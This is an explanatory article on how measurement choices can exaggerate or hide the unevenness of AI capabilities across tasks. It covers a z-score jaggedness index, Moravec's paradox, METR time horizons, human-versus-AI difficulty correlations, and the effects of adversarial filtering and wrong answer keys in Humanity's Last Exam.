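# How measurement errors can exaggerate or hide the jaggedness of AI capabilities

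## What jaggedness means and how it is calculated

Jaggedness is unevenness in an AI system's abilities across tasks, relative to the pattern of human abilities. A large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text, may beat nearly every contestant in a mathematics competition and still misread a simple drawing. Researchers describe this unevenness with a capability profile. To make one, they choose a set of tasks or abilities, test the system on each, and compare its level with that of people. A peak is a task on which the system performs far better relative to humans than it generally does, and a gap is one on which it performs far worse.

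Some peaks and gaps in an AI system's test results reflect its capabilities, while others are measurement artifacts, caused by how it was tested. For example, a test may use a format the model handles badly, or its answers may have leaked into the training data. Telling the two apart requires a definition of jaggedness precise enough to calculate with, which the term did not originally have.

### Where the term comes from

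The image of a jagged frontier comes from an experiment described in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave realistic business tasks to 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4, then the most capable model. On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who had it completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better results. On another task, chosen because it was beyond the model's abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution. The researchers used "jagged technological frontier" to describe the line between tasks the model could do and tasks of seemingly similar difficulty that it could not. Ethan Mollick, a co-author, recalled in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* that they wanted a name for successes and failures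 that did not follow human intuitions about difficulty. Because the experiment measured people working with a model, it did not establish how to measure the model alone.

In July 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy applied the word to the systems themselves in *Jagged Intelligence*, a short post on X. His examples were models that solved complex mathematics problems but wrongly answered whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger, and models that could identify thousands of species of dogs or flowers but could not tell whether two circles overlapped. O'Toole (2026) records in *Phrase*, a note on the expression's history, that Mollick replied within minutes with a link to the 2023 paper, and that Karpathy acknowledged he might have come across it. Karpathy judged the models' successes and failures by human standards, and contrasted them with human development, in which many abilities rise together from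 birth to adulthood. An essay in The Yale Review, also titled *Jagged Intelligence*, similarly observes that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI.

Other papers use "jaggedness" in different senses, so their results do not apply to the sense used here. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) calls performance jagged only if it is superhuman at some aspects of a task and subhuman at others. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) is about reliability, because a model can answer one prompt correctly and a similar-looking one wrongly. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) extends the term to unevenness across model sizes, amounts of reasoning and levels of difficulty.

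### Smooth does not mean equal scores

Jaggedness is measured relative to human performance, which is itself uneven. Suppose adults average 90% on a vocabulary test and 30% on a test of mental multiplication. A model that also scores 90% and 30% counts as smooth because it follows the human pattern. A model that scores 60% on both is jagged because it is worse than people at vocabulary and better at multiplication. A system that outperforms humans by the same margin on every task is also smooth, however large the margin.

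In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Google DeepMind, January 2026), Morris, Altman and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure.

The tester begins by choosing tasks. One option is to take categories from psychology, such as memory and reasoning. Theories of human cognition supply ten to twenty of these, few enough to read at a glance, but a high score in one may not predict useful work by an AI model. Practical skills such as coding or writing mean more to users, but the official catalogues of skills are very long (one lists about 14,000), and any short selection is partly arbitrary. A tester can also choose tasks based on what people use AI for, in which case the profile changes whenever their habits do.

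The human baseline is the human performance that serves as the standard. Morris and colleagues allow it to come from either a representative sample of adults or a sample of experts. They compare the model alone with unaided people, which they call a simplification because both usually work with tools.

The tester then converts each of the system's scores into a z-score, which is the number of human standard deviations it is above or below the human average. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If human scores follow a bell curve, a system with a z-score of 1 scores higher than about 84% of people. This conversion puts exam points and percentages on one scale.

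Extreme values need treatment before anyone combines them. A pocket calculator stands so far above people at long multiplication that this one task would swamp the rest of a profile, and where no human can do a task at all, the human standard deviation is zero and the z-score infinite. Morris and colleagues therefore clip the z-scores at a limit C, which they set at 3 in their example: anything above 3 counts as 3, and anything below −3 as −3. They concede that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a human percentile. The 99th percentile corresponds to a z-score of 2.3 and the 99.9th to 3.1. The clipped z-score for task i is

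zᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ))

where xᵢ is the system's score, μᵢ the human average and σᵢ the human standard deviation on that task.

The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these z-scores across the N tasks in the profile:

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

Here z̄ is the average of the system's own z-scores, and J is the square root of the average squared distance of those z-scores from z̄. J runs from 0, for a perfectly smooth profile, to C, for a system at the upper limit on half the tasks and at the lower limit on the other half. J measures only spread, so a system with z-scores of 3 and 1 has a J of 1, as does a system with z-scores of 1 and −1, although only the second system scores below the average human on one of the tasks.

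### The worked example

Morris and colleagues apply the formulas to two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is an American mathematics competition with a maximum score of 15, on which human contestants average 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles: the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The human average there is 64.2%, and Morris and colleagues enter a standard deviation of 22.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 13.20 on the competition and 41% on the puzzles:

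AIME 2025: (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99

ARC-AGI-1: (41 − 64.2) / 22.8 = −1.02

The average of the two z-scores is 0.49, and each lies 1.50 away from it, so J = 1.50. (With only two tasks, J is always half the distance between the z-scores.) Gemini 3 Pro scores 14.25 in mathematics and 75% in visual reasoning, which gives z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47, so J = 0.91. The newer model gained 0.30 standard deviations in mathematics and 1.49 in visual reasoning, so both scores rose and the gap between them narrowed. Because it beats the human average on both tests, it would no longer be jagged under the stricter definition, which requires a model to be superhuman at some tasks and subhuman at others.

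Morris and colleagues offer the figures only to illustrate the method. They do not endorse the two tests, and they leave the measurement of real models to later research. This caution is sensible because two of the three numbers in every z-score describe the people a model is compared with, and here those people differ between the tests. The mathematics test uses competition entrants, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts, while the puzzle test uses ordinary crowd workers. J would change if both tests used the same group.

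The calculation also uses the wrong spread for the puzzle scores. The puzzle figures come from *H-ARC*, in which LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) gave most participants five puzzles and three attempts at each. Their 22.8 points measure how much success rates vary across the 400 puzzles, some of which are harder than others, but the formula requires the variation across people. That may well be larger, since about a third of the participants solved every puzzle they tried and a sixth solved none, although luck explains part of this because each person tried so few puzzles. If the variation across people were 30 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-score would be −0.77 and its J 1.38, with no change in the model.

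Human data taken from other studies cause a similar problem in *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark that puts AI agents through psychological experiments. Most of its human averages come from published studies that used somewhat different materials. For example, the pictures in its visual recognition task are probably easier than the original photographs. People would likely beat the published average on them too, so the agents' z-scores come out too high.

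*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a second Google DeepMind framework, proposes giving people and AI systems the same tasks, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. A system's score for each of ten mental faculties is the percentage of the human sample that it outperforms. This score cannot exceed 100, so it needs no clipping, but it also cannot distinguish a system slightly better than everyone in the sample from one that is vastly better. Unlike Morris and colleagues, Burnell and colleagues test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and this choice can change the shape of the profile.

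### Performance and competence

Jaggedness concerns what a system is able to do, but even an error-free z-score reflects only what it did on a test. Cognitive scientists call what a system can do its competence and what it does its performance. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that comparisons between people and machines had neglected this difference.

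He takes the study of infants as his model. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but they stare longer when psychologists show them an object floating without support, as if surprised. They had the knowledge but lacked the motor control to show it. Something similar happened with image classifiers that confidently labelled patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle". This seems absurd to people, who can describe a picture however they like, but the classifier has to pick from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose labels from that list, they agreed with the classifier more often than chance would predict, which suggests that part of the strangeness came from the restricted choice of labels.

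Some failures cannot be explained away like this. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, which people find trivial, and all nine performed at or near chance. Firestone considered other explanations for the gap and concluded that it was real. Human limitations could not explain it, since people did better, and people and networks had the same two labels to choose from.

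Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, extend the argument to language models. They observe that researchers readily doubt a good score but tend to accept a bad one. One bias they describe is assuming that a model that fails a test of some ability always lacks that ability. An earlier study had found that people beat language models at handling sentences with nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When Lampinen put a few examples into the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. The other bias is dismissing a success because the model reached it in a way that humans don't. A model can add if it has learned a general procedure for addition, even an unfamiliar one, but not if it has only memorised a table of sums.

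This reasoning has limits because the obstacles can be tested. Otherwise it would excuse every failure, since a defender can always name another obstacle. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists several: the format of the prompt, the way software cuts text into chunks called tokens, the length of the input, and restrictions on the output. A tester can vary one of them and see whether the score changes, as Lampinen did.

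Accuracy alone can overstate a model's reasoning ability when puzzles are presented as text and understate it when the same puzzles are presented as images. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used ConceptARC, a set of 480 grid puzzles in the style of ARC, each built around a simple idea such as "inside and outside". They asked for both the answer and the rule behind it. When the grids were presented as text, with numbers for colours, OpenAI's model o3 with programming tools solved 75.6% of them, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of o3's correct answers rested on a rule that missed the intended idea or did not fit the examples. For people the figure was about 7%, though roughly a fifth of their rules were too unclear to classify. When the grids were presented as images, o3 solved only 29.2%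 but stated the intended rule for 40.0%.

Millière and Rathkopf's warning applies here, since an unintended rule may be unlike a human's without being bad. Beger and colleagues accept that such rules are not wrong in themselves, but worry that they generalise poorly. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the shapes by size, then by the number that happened to encode their colour, and removed the first two. This rule fitted every example but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

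### Three errors in a profile

A **false peak** is a task on which the system appears to stand out but does not. A **false gap** is an apparent weakness caused by the test. **False smoothness** is a profile that is flatter than the system's actual abilities because the measurement has hidden a real peak or gap.

All three errors could affect the J of 1.50 above. If the grid format hides some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's visual reasoning, the −1.02 is partly a false gap and J is too high. If competition answers had leaked into its training data, the 1.99 would be partly a false peak, and J would again be too high. But the figure may also contain some false smoothness, because the mathematics z-score compares the model with competition entrants, who are a demanding standard. Comparing it with ordinary adults instead would raise both that score and J. Because such errors can offset one another, a plausible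 J does not show that the measurement is sound.

| Step | What can go wrong | Error that can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing tasks | The tester keeps questions that AI models fail, or collects known AI successes | False gap; false peak |
| Choosing the humans | Experts set the standard on one task and the general public on another | Any of the three |
| Presenting the task | The format hides an ability or offers a shortcut | False gap; false peak |
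| Bringing out the best performance | Poor prompts, missing tools or too little computing effort | False gap; false smoothness if this holds back a strong task |
| Guarding against leaks | The model has seen the questions or answers in training | False peak; false smoothness if this lifts a weak task |
| Scoring repeated attempts | One success in many tries is enough, or one failure counts as failing the task | False peak; false gap |
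| Combining the scores | Averages, clipping and tests near their maximum flatten differences | False smoothness |

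## Comparing what is hard for humans with what is hard for AI

For a perfectly smooth AI system, tasks would rank in roughly the same order of difficulty as they do for people. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the best-known claim that real systems don't follow this pattern. People usually quote it as a rule that what is hard for humans is easy for AI, and vice versa. Moravec's own claim was narrower and holds up better.

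### What Moravec observed

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. He had seen this difficulty in the laboratory. *Robots That Rove* (Moravec, 1984) describes early systems in which a computer with a camera and a mechanical arm tried to pick up blocks from a table. These computers were more powerful than those that had earlier done well at chess, geometry and calculus, but they found and grabbed a block only sometimes, with luck. The Stanford Cart, a mobile robot that steered by television camera, computed for about 15 minutes before each one-metre move and took about five hours to cross a large room.

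In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec later estimated that the average computer of the day was roughly a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas of reasoning such as chess, and roughly a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world.

Moravec's explanation was that survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain became efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are still bad at it. They overlook this difference because everyone sees and walks well, and nothing could reason better than people until computers came along. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) gives longhand arithmetic as the extreme case, in which tens of billions of neurons process only about one digit a second. How hard a task feels is therefore a poor guide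 to how much computation it needs.

This compares two groups of abilities. It does not imply that a hard chess problem is easier for a computer than a simple one, or that machines will do well at everything people do badly. The popular rule covers all tasks, so it does imply something like that. It amounts to saying that difficulty for humans and difficulty for AI are negatively correlated.

The belief that higher reasoning is easy to automate and recognition very hard predates Moravec's book. Newell (1983), a founder of AI research, called it a "myth" and attributed it to a division of labour in the field. One group of researchers worked on recognising patterns such as letters and speech, while the AI community worked on games, theorems and puzzles and regarded recognition as intellectually shallow by comparison.

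### How selection can create the paradox

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (January 2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that nobody had tested the paradox, and that it mostly reflects which problems AI researchers consider worth their time. Testing it would require measuring how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI.

Tasks fall into four groups, depending on whether they are easy or hard for people and for AI, but researchers pay attention mainly to two. Tasks that only people find easy, such as playing soccer, are attractive challenges. Web search is valuable as a product because it is hard for people and easy for AI. Researchers rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe. Problems that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or stock prices, also get little attention because there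 is so little progress to report.

A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that half of 1,000 tasks are hard for people and half are hard for AI, with no relation between the two, so that each quadrant holds 250 tasks. Now suppose researchers overlook 90% of the tasks in the two uninteresting quadrants.

| Quadrant | All tasks | Tasks that researchers discuss |
|---|---|---|
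| Easy for both | 250 | 25 |
| Hard for both | 250 | 25 |
| Easy for people, hard for AI | 250 | 250 |
| Hard for people, easy for AI | 250 | 250 |
| Correlation | 0 | −0.82 |

Because half the tasks are still hard for people and half are still hard for AI, the correlation equals the share of tasks on which the two difficulties agree minus the share on which they disagree. In the full set that is 500/1,000 − 500/1,000 = 0. In the reduced set it is 50/550 − 500/550 = −0.82. Selection can also reverse the sign of a real correlation. If the true correlation were +0.5, with 750 tasks in agreement and 250 in disagreement, keeping only one in ten of the agreeing tasks, as before, would leave 75 in agreement and 250 in disagreement, and the correlation would be −0.54.

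The jaggedness index, J, also rises. If the system has a z-score of 1 on tasks that are hard only for people, −1 on tasks that are hard only for AI, and 0 on the rest, J is 0.71 for the 1,000 tasks and 0.95 for the 550, although the system is the same. Tests built to contain only AI failures are a more extreme case of this kind of selection.

The calculation shows only that selection could have produced the paradox. Narayanan is right that nobody has drawn a fair sample of all tasks, and it is unclear what would count as one. But researchers have compared how hard tasks are for humans and for AI within particular kinds of work.

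### Human time as a measure of difficulty

The most influential comparison comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, measured a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that ranged from picking out a file type in seconds to projects of many hours. They paid professionals to attempt most of them and averaged the times of the successful attempts, using researchers' estimates where they had no timings. Then they ran each AI agent about eight times on every task and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

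p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Two values are estimated from the data: β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h, the agent's time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. If an agent has a one-hour horizon and a β of 0.5, with logarithms to base 2, a four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so p = σ(−1), or 27%. For a 15-minute task, p is 73%.

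A horizon of one hour describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish much faster than people. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. METR also reports horizons for 80% success, which are shorter. The tasks can no longer measure the newest models well, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last updated in May 2026, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

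Kwa and colleagues found that tasks that took people longer were also harder for AI, the opposite of what the popular rule implies. The logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in AI's average success rates. That figure is high partly because the tasks ranged from about a second to 30 hours, and almost any sensible measure of difficulty would separate the shortest from the longest.

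Human completion time predicts AI success much less well among tasks of similar length. METR looked at tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed an enlarged set of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, estimating each task's difficulty for AI mainly from which systems solved it. Overall, difficulty for AI rose with human time, but it hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

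The link also weakens outside METR's tasks. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge AI output on more than 6,000 kinds of job task involving text. When a task took people ten times as long, the share of output that was usable without edits fell by only about 6.6 percentage points from an average of 60%. About half of the job families showed no statistically significant decline. The method may partly explain why the decline was so small. The study used GPT-4 to screen out tasks on which AI would save little time, which probably removed many of the hardest ones for AI, and it relied on workers' own reports of task length. But METR (2026) notes a similar result on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, where the price of a job did not predict whether a model would succeed.

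The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of how hard it is for AI. Toby Ord points out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that AI systems fail at some simple spatial puzzles that people solve in moments, and quickly finish some work that would take people an extremely long time.

### Comparisons question by question

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) measured human difficulty more directly in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, all now obsolete, on addition, anagrams, geography, science and text editing. They estimated what percentage of people would fail each question, using features such as the number of digits to carry in a sum. Accuracy fell as human difficulty rose for nearly every model and subject, but models still got some of the easiest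 questions wrong. For example, a model that could add very long numbers might fail at 3,913 plus 92. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty.

Newer studies mostly find a moderate positive relation between what is hard for people and what is hard for AI. They generally report a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. *RIDE* (2025) found a correlation of −0.52 between the rated human difficulty of 2,000 competition mathematics questions and the accuracy of 35 models, so questions rated harder for people tended to be harder for models too. *HUME* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between the scores of people and models on 19 language tests.

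The largest human sample comes from German medical licensing examinations. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* (Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models with student results from 119,878 sittings. On questions without images, the correlation between difficulty for students and difficulty for models was 0.32 for the first examination and 0.33 for the second. The true relationship may be stronger, because the leading models missed at most about 2% of these questions, which left few errors to compare.

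Cirkel and colleagues also identified the questions that were hardest for students and for models. In the first examination, at least 70% of students missed each of 128 questions, and GPT-5.4 answered 99.2% of these correctly. At least two of the leading models missed each of 93 questions. The two sets shared only 12 questions, but this doesn't support the popular rule, because sets of the same sizes drawn at random from the 3,227 questions would share only about four. In the second examination the overlap was 40, against about 20 expected by chance. Students also did worse than usual on the questions that models missed, averaging 56% in the first examination compared with 71% overall.

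*The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, also found that models generally did better on items that more people had solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items that people had missed in all three attempts. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) found that Japanese quiz questions trouble models more than people when the answer is a number or has no Wikipedia entry.

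Some comparisons find almost no relation between what is hard for humans and what is hard for AI, partly because they use weaker measures of human difficulty. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports little or no positive correlation on most of its datasets, but its human measures include expert labels of easy, medium and hard, which may not match how people perform. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) reports that disagreement between human markers of short school answers did not predict model errors. But markers can disagree because an answer is ambiguous or the marking guide is vague, and neither makes a question difficult in the usual sense.

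Humans and AI can also be compared by effort, since reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), models wrote more on the items that took people longer, even after the analysis adjusted for question length. But in *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used invented words, o4-mini did this only inconsistently and DeepSeek-R1 not at all.

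None of these studies found a value close to the calculated −0.82. Within the kinds of work they cover, human and AI difficulty are usually somewhat aligned and sometimes unrelated, which is strong evidence against the popular rule. It is little evidence for or against Moravec's own claim, because none of the tasks involved moving a body through the world.

### Evolution, robots and computer vision

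Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, defends a refined version of the evolutionary argument, in which a skill is hard to copy if it is old and if getting better at it greatly helped animals survive and reproduce. Age alone is not enough, since animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange data far faster than people do. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, while mathematical research meets neither.

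Evolution could improve the brain's design and its way of learning, but it cannot have stored these skills in the genome directly. Erdil estimates that the genome holds about 400 megabytes of information and the brain's connections about 100 terabytes. Because current AI systems already use at least as much computation as the brain and far more data, he infers that the brain has better algorithms for at least some tasks.

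His argument also explains why the paradox is surprising. Heavy selection for an ability leaves people with similar levels of it, and people judge a task easy when nearly everyone does it about equally well. They call chess hard because the best players are so much better than the rest.

The z-scores in a capability profile divide by the human standard deviation, which would be small for old skills if Erdil is right about this. Suppose a system scores 10 points below the human average on both a reasoning test and a movement test. If the standard deviation is 20 points on the reasoning test and 2 on the movement test, the z-scores before any clipping are −0.5 and −5, so the same shortfall in points looks ten times as large on the movement test.

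Narayanan doubts that reasoning is a separate, recent skill that machines can acquire without the older skills it depends on. The programs Moravec had in mind, such as the block-moving planner STRIPS, worked only in small worlds with complete rules. Moravec conceded much of this in Edge's *Ripples and Puddles*, where he wrote that reasoning programs matched people only in narrow fields.

The best evidence for the evolutionary view is that robots still lag. METR estimated in January 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, compared with nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 on software tasks. But the coffee figure is a rough estimate for one general-purpose model, and specialised robots may do better.

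Computer vision is the best evidence against using the argument to make forecasts. Recognising objects is an ancient skill, and it was once a standard example of the paradox. Around 2012, deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on many examples, suddenly improved performance. Narayanan points out that most of the underlying ideas existed before Moravec's book. Researchers lacked fast enough hardware until they started using graphics processors. He warns that robotics could change just as abruptly.

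This is weaker evidence against Moravec's view than it first appears, because he expected machines to master perception eventually. He blamed the lag on weak computers and expected it to shrink as they improved, which is broadly what happened in vision. But the same reasoning led him to suggest in 2000 that robots able to do almost any simple chore might exist by 2010. Computers became powerful enough by his estimate, but the robots did not appear. Evolution may help explain why a skill took so long to automate, but no one has been able to use it to predict when a skill will be automated.

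### Differences within and between domains

The two sides are partly making different comparisons. Within a domain, such as software or medical questions, tasks that are harder for people can also be harder for AI, even if the domain as a whole is easier or harder for AI than human experience would suggest.

Three arithmetic tasks might have difficulties of 6, 7 and 8 for humans and 1, 2 and 3 for AI, while three physical tasks have difficulties of 1, 2 and 3 for humans and 6, 7 and 8 for AI. Within each group, the correlation between human and AI difficulty is 1. Across all six tasks, it is −0.81. Biased selection produced almost the same figure from tasks whose human and AI difficulties were unrelated, so a negative correlation alone cannot show whether the cause is biased selection or the mixing of domains. To tell them apart, a tester has to know how the tasks were chosen and which domains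 they came from.

The German examinations contain both patterns. Among questions without images, those that were harder for students also tended to be harder for models. Questions with images were somewhat harder for students, whose average on the first examination fell from 71.2% on questions without images to 64.3% on questions with them. Claude Opus 4.6 fell much further, from 99.3% to 82.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 2.3 percentage points, fewer than the students, but its error rate rose about sevenfold while theirs rose by about a quarter. Cirkel and colleagues caution that such ratios are sensitive to how few errors a model makes to begin with.

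Moravec was therefore right that there is a large difference between domains, and Narayanan is right that it doesn't hold for every task and isn't permanent. AI performance can also vary within a domain. Models now recognise objects well, but several of those tested in the German examinations still lost many marks when a question included an image. A single low score on a visual test could reflect the whole domain, one part of it or one odd task. To tell these apart, a tester needs several tasks of varying human difficulty from each domain.

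## Tests built from AI failures and lists of AI successes

The makers of some AI tests use adversarial filtering, which means they run existing models on candidate questions and keep the ones the models get wrong. The models' own results determine what goes into the test, unlike in the selection that may lie behind Moravec's paradox. When developers announce a new model, they do the opposite and highlight the tests on which it does well.

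### Building Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known filtered test is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions released in 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain that leading models already scored over 90% on popular tests, which left little room to measure further progress. They offered experts $500,000 in prizes and co-authorship of their paper to attract harder questions, and nearly 1,000 people contributed.

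Each question went through these steps:

1. The contributor wrote a question, an answer and an explanation of the answer.
2. Software put the question to leading models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two other OpenAI models if it had no image.
3. GPT-4o checked the models' answers against the contributor's.
4. A question that required an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess.
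5. Reviewers with graduate degrees scored the surviving questions and suggested improvements, and the organisers and selected reviewers made the final choice.

Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 stumped the models. The filter also affected how contributors wrote questions. If a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for example by varying the number of answer choices.

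The first published scores ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini. Phan and colleagues call these low scores "partially by design". But the questions were also hard for Grok 2, which was not used to screen them and scored only 3.0%. By August 2026, scores had risen to 55.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 54.9% for Claude Opus 5 on the *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. Artificial Analysis (2026) has since replaced HLE in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions.

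### What filtering does to a score

A model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Suppose a model has a 0.9 probability of answering each of 500 questions correctly and a 0.3 probability for each of another 500. Its expected score is (450 + 150) / 1,000 = 60%. On a single run it should fail 50 of the easier questions and 350 of the harder ones. If a tester keeps only those 400, the model has scored 0% on them by construction. On a fresh run, its expected score is

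(50 × 0.9 + 350 × 0.3) / 400 = 150 / 400 = 37.5%

The model did not improve between the two runs. Questions passed the filter partly because they were hard for the model and partly because the model was unlucky, and the bad luck doesn't carry over to the second run. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Filtering also made the test harder by raising the share of harder questions from half to seven-eighths. But that accounts for only 22.5 points of the fall from 60% to 0%, and luck accounts for the other 37.5.

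More generally,

expected score on a fresh run = p̄ − Var(p) / (1 − p̄)

where p̄ is the model's average probability of success on the original questions and Var(p) is the variance of those probabilities, or their standard deviation squared. Here that is 0.6 − 0.09 / 0.4 = 0.375. If the model had a 0.6 chance on every question, the variance would be zero and the fresh run would give 60%, because the filter would have selected for nothing but luck. If it always answered 60% of the questions correctly and never the rest, the fresh run would give 0%.

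Stricter filters remove more luck. If the tester keeps only questions the model fails twice, about 250 remain and the expected score on a third run is 31.2%. HLE's filter used four to six models, so little luck was left, but o1 still scored 8.0% on questions it had helped to screen. Phan and colleagues attribute such scores to this kind of noise and warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

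Filtering can create a false gap in a capability profile. Suppose people also average 60% on the original 1,000 questions, with a standard deviation of 15 points, so the model's z-score is 0. If the tester compares the model's 37.5% on the filtered questions with the human average on the full set, its z-score falls to (37.5 − 60) / 15 = −1.5. If the profile has one other task, on which the model's z-score is 0, J rises from 0 to 0.75. Giving people the same 400 questions would not fully correct this, because the tester chose questions that the model had failed, whether or not people fail them too.

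Filtering can also hide differences in a model's ability between subjects within a test. If the 500 easier questions are all about geography and the 500 harder ones all about geometry, the model scores 0% in both subjects on the run used for filtering, which hides a 60-point difference. HLE may have hidden differences in GPT-4o's abilities in this way. The model scored between 0.9% and 5.0% in each of eight subject groups on the text-only questions, and these scores don't show whether it was generally better at physics or the humanities.

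### Wrong answer keys

Filtering also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. If a contributor's answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, so the question passes the filter. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys and that models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps all 50 faulty questions but only 190 sound ones, so the share with wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%. Human review can catch some of these, but HLE's organisers did not expect reviewers to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes.

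In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of HLE's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. Phan and colleagues reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Their estimate for the whole public set was 15.4%. They attribute much of the difference from FutureHouse's figure to method, because their 18% would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question. In physics, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed HLE questions had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense.

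The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered all 2,500 questions. The team, from Alibaba, judged 668 sound as published, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect scores. On text-only questions whose wording or answer the team corrected, models gained about 30 to 40 percentage points. GPT-5.2, for example, rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. Across all text-only questions, it gained about 10 points, which implies that the corrected questions make up about a quarter of that set.

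Wrong keys therefore made the models look weaker than they were, although the audit may overstate by how much. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to help find suspicious questions and suggest repairs, before experts made the final decisions. A wrong key that matched the models' answers would have attracted less suspicion, so the audit was more likely to find errors that had lowered models' scores. Correcting the errors raised scores most in physics and in biology and medicine, so the errors had also distorted comparisons between subjects. But they do not explain all of the low scores, since models still missed about half of the corrected questions.

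### Hunting for failures

Many people look for AI failures informally by trying trick questions on a chatbot and posting the most embarrassing answers. Others then repeat the questions or invent variations. Some searches are more organised. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), for example, offered prize money for questions that models could not answer.

A list of failures cannot give a failure rate, because a rate also requires the number of attempts. Suppose people ask each of two models a million easy questions. The first model fails once in 100 questions and the second once in 10,000, so the first produces 10,000 failures and the second 100. Someone who collects the 50 funniest failures of each model will have two lists of the same length, although the first model fails 100 times as often. A popular model will also have more recorded failures than an obscure one simply because more people use it.

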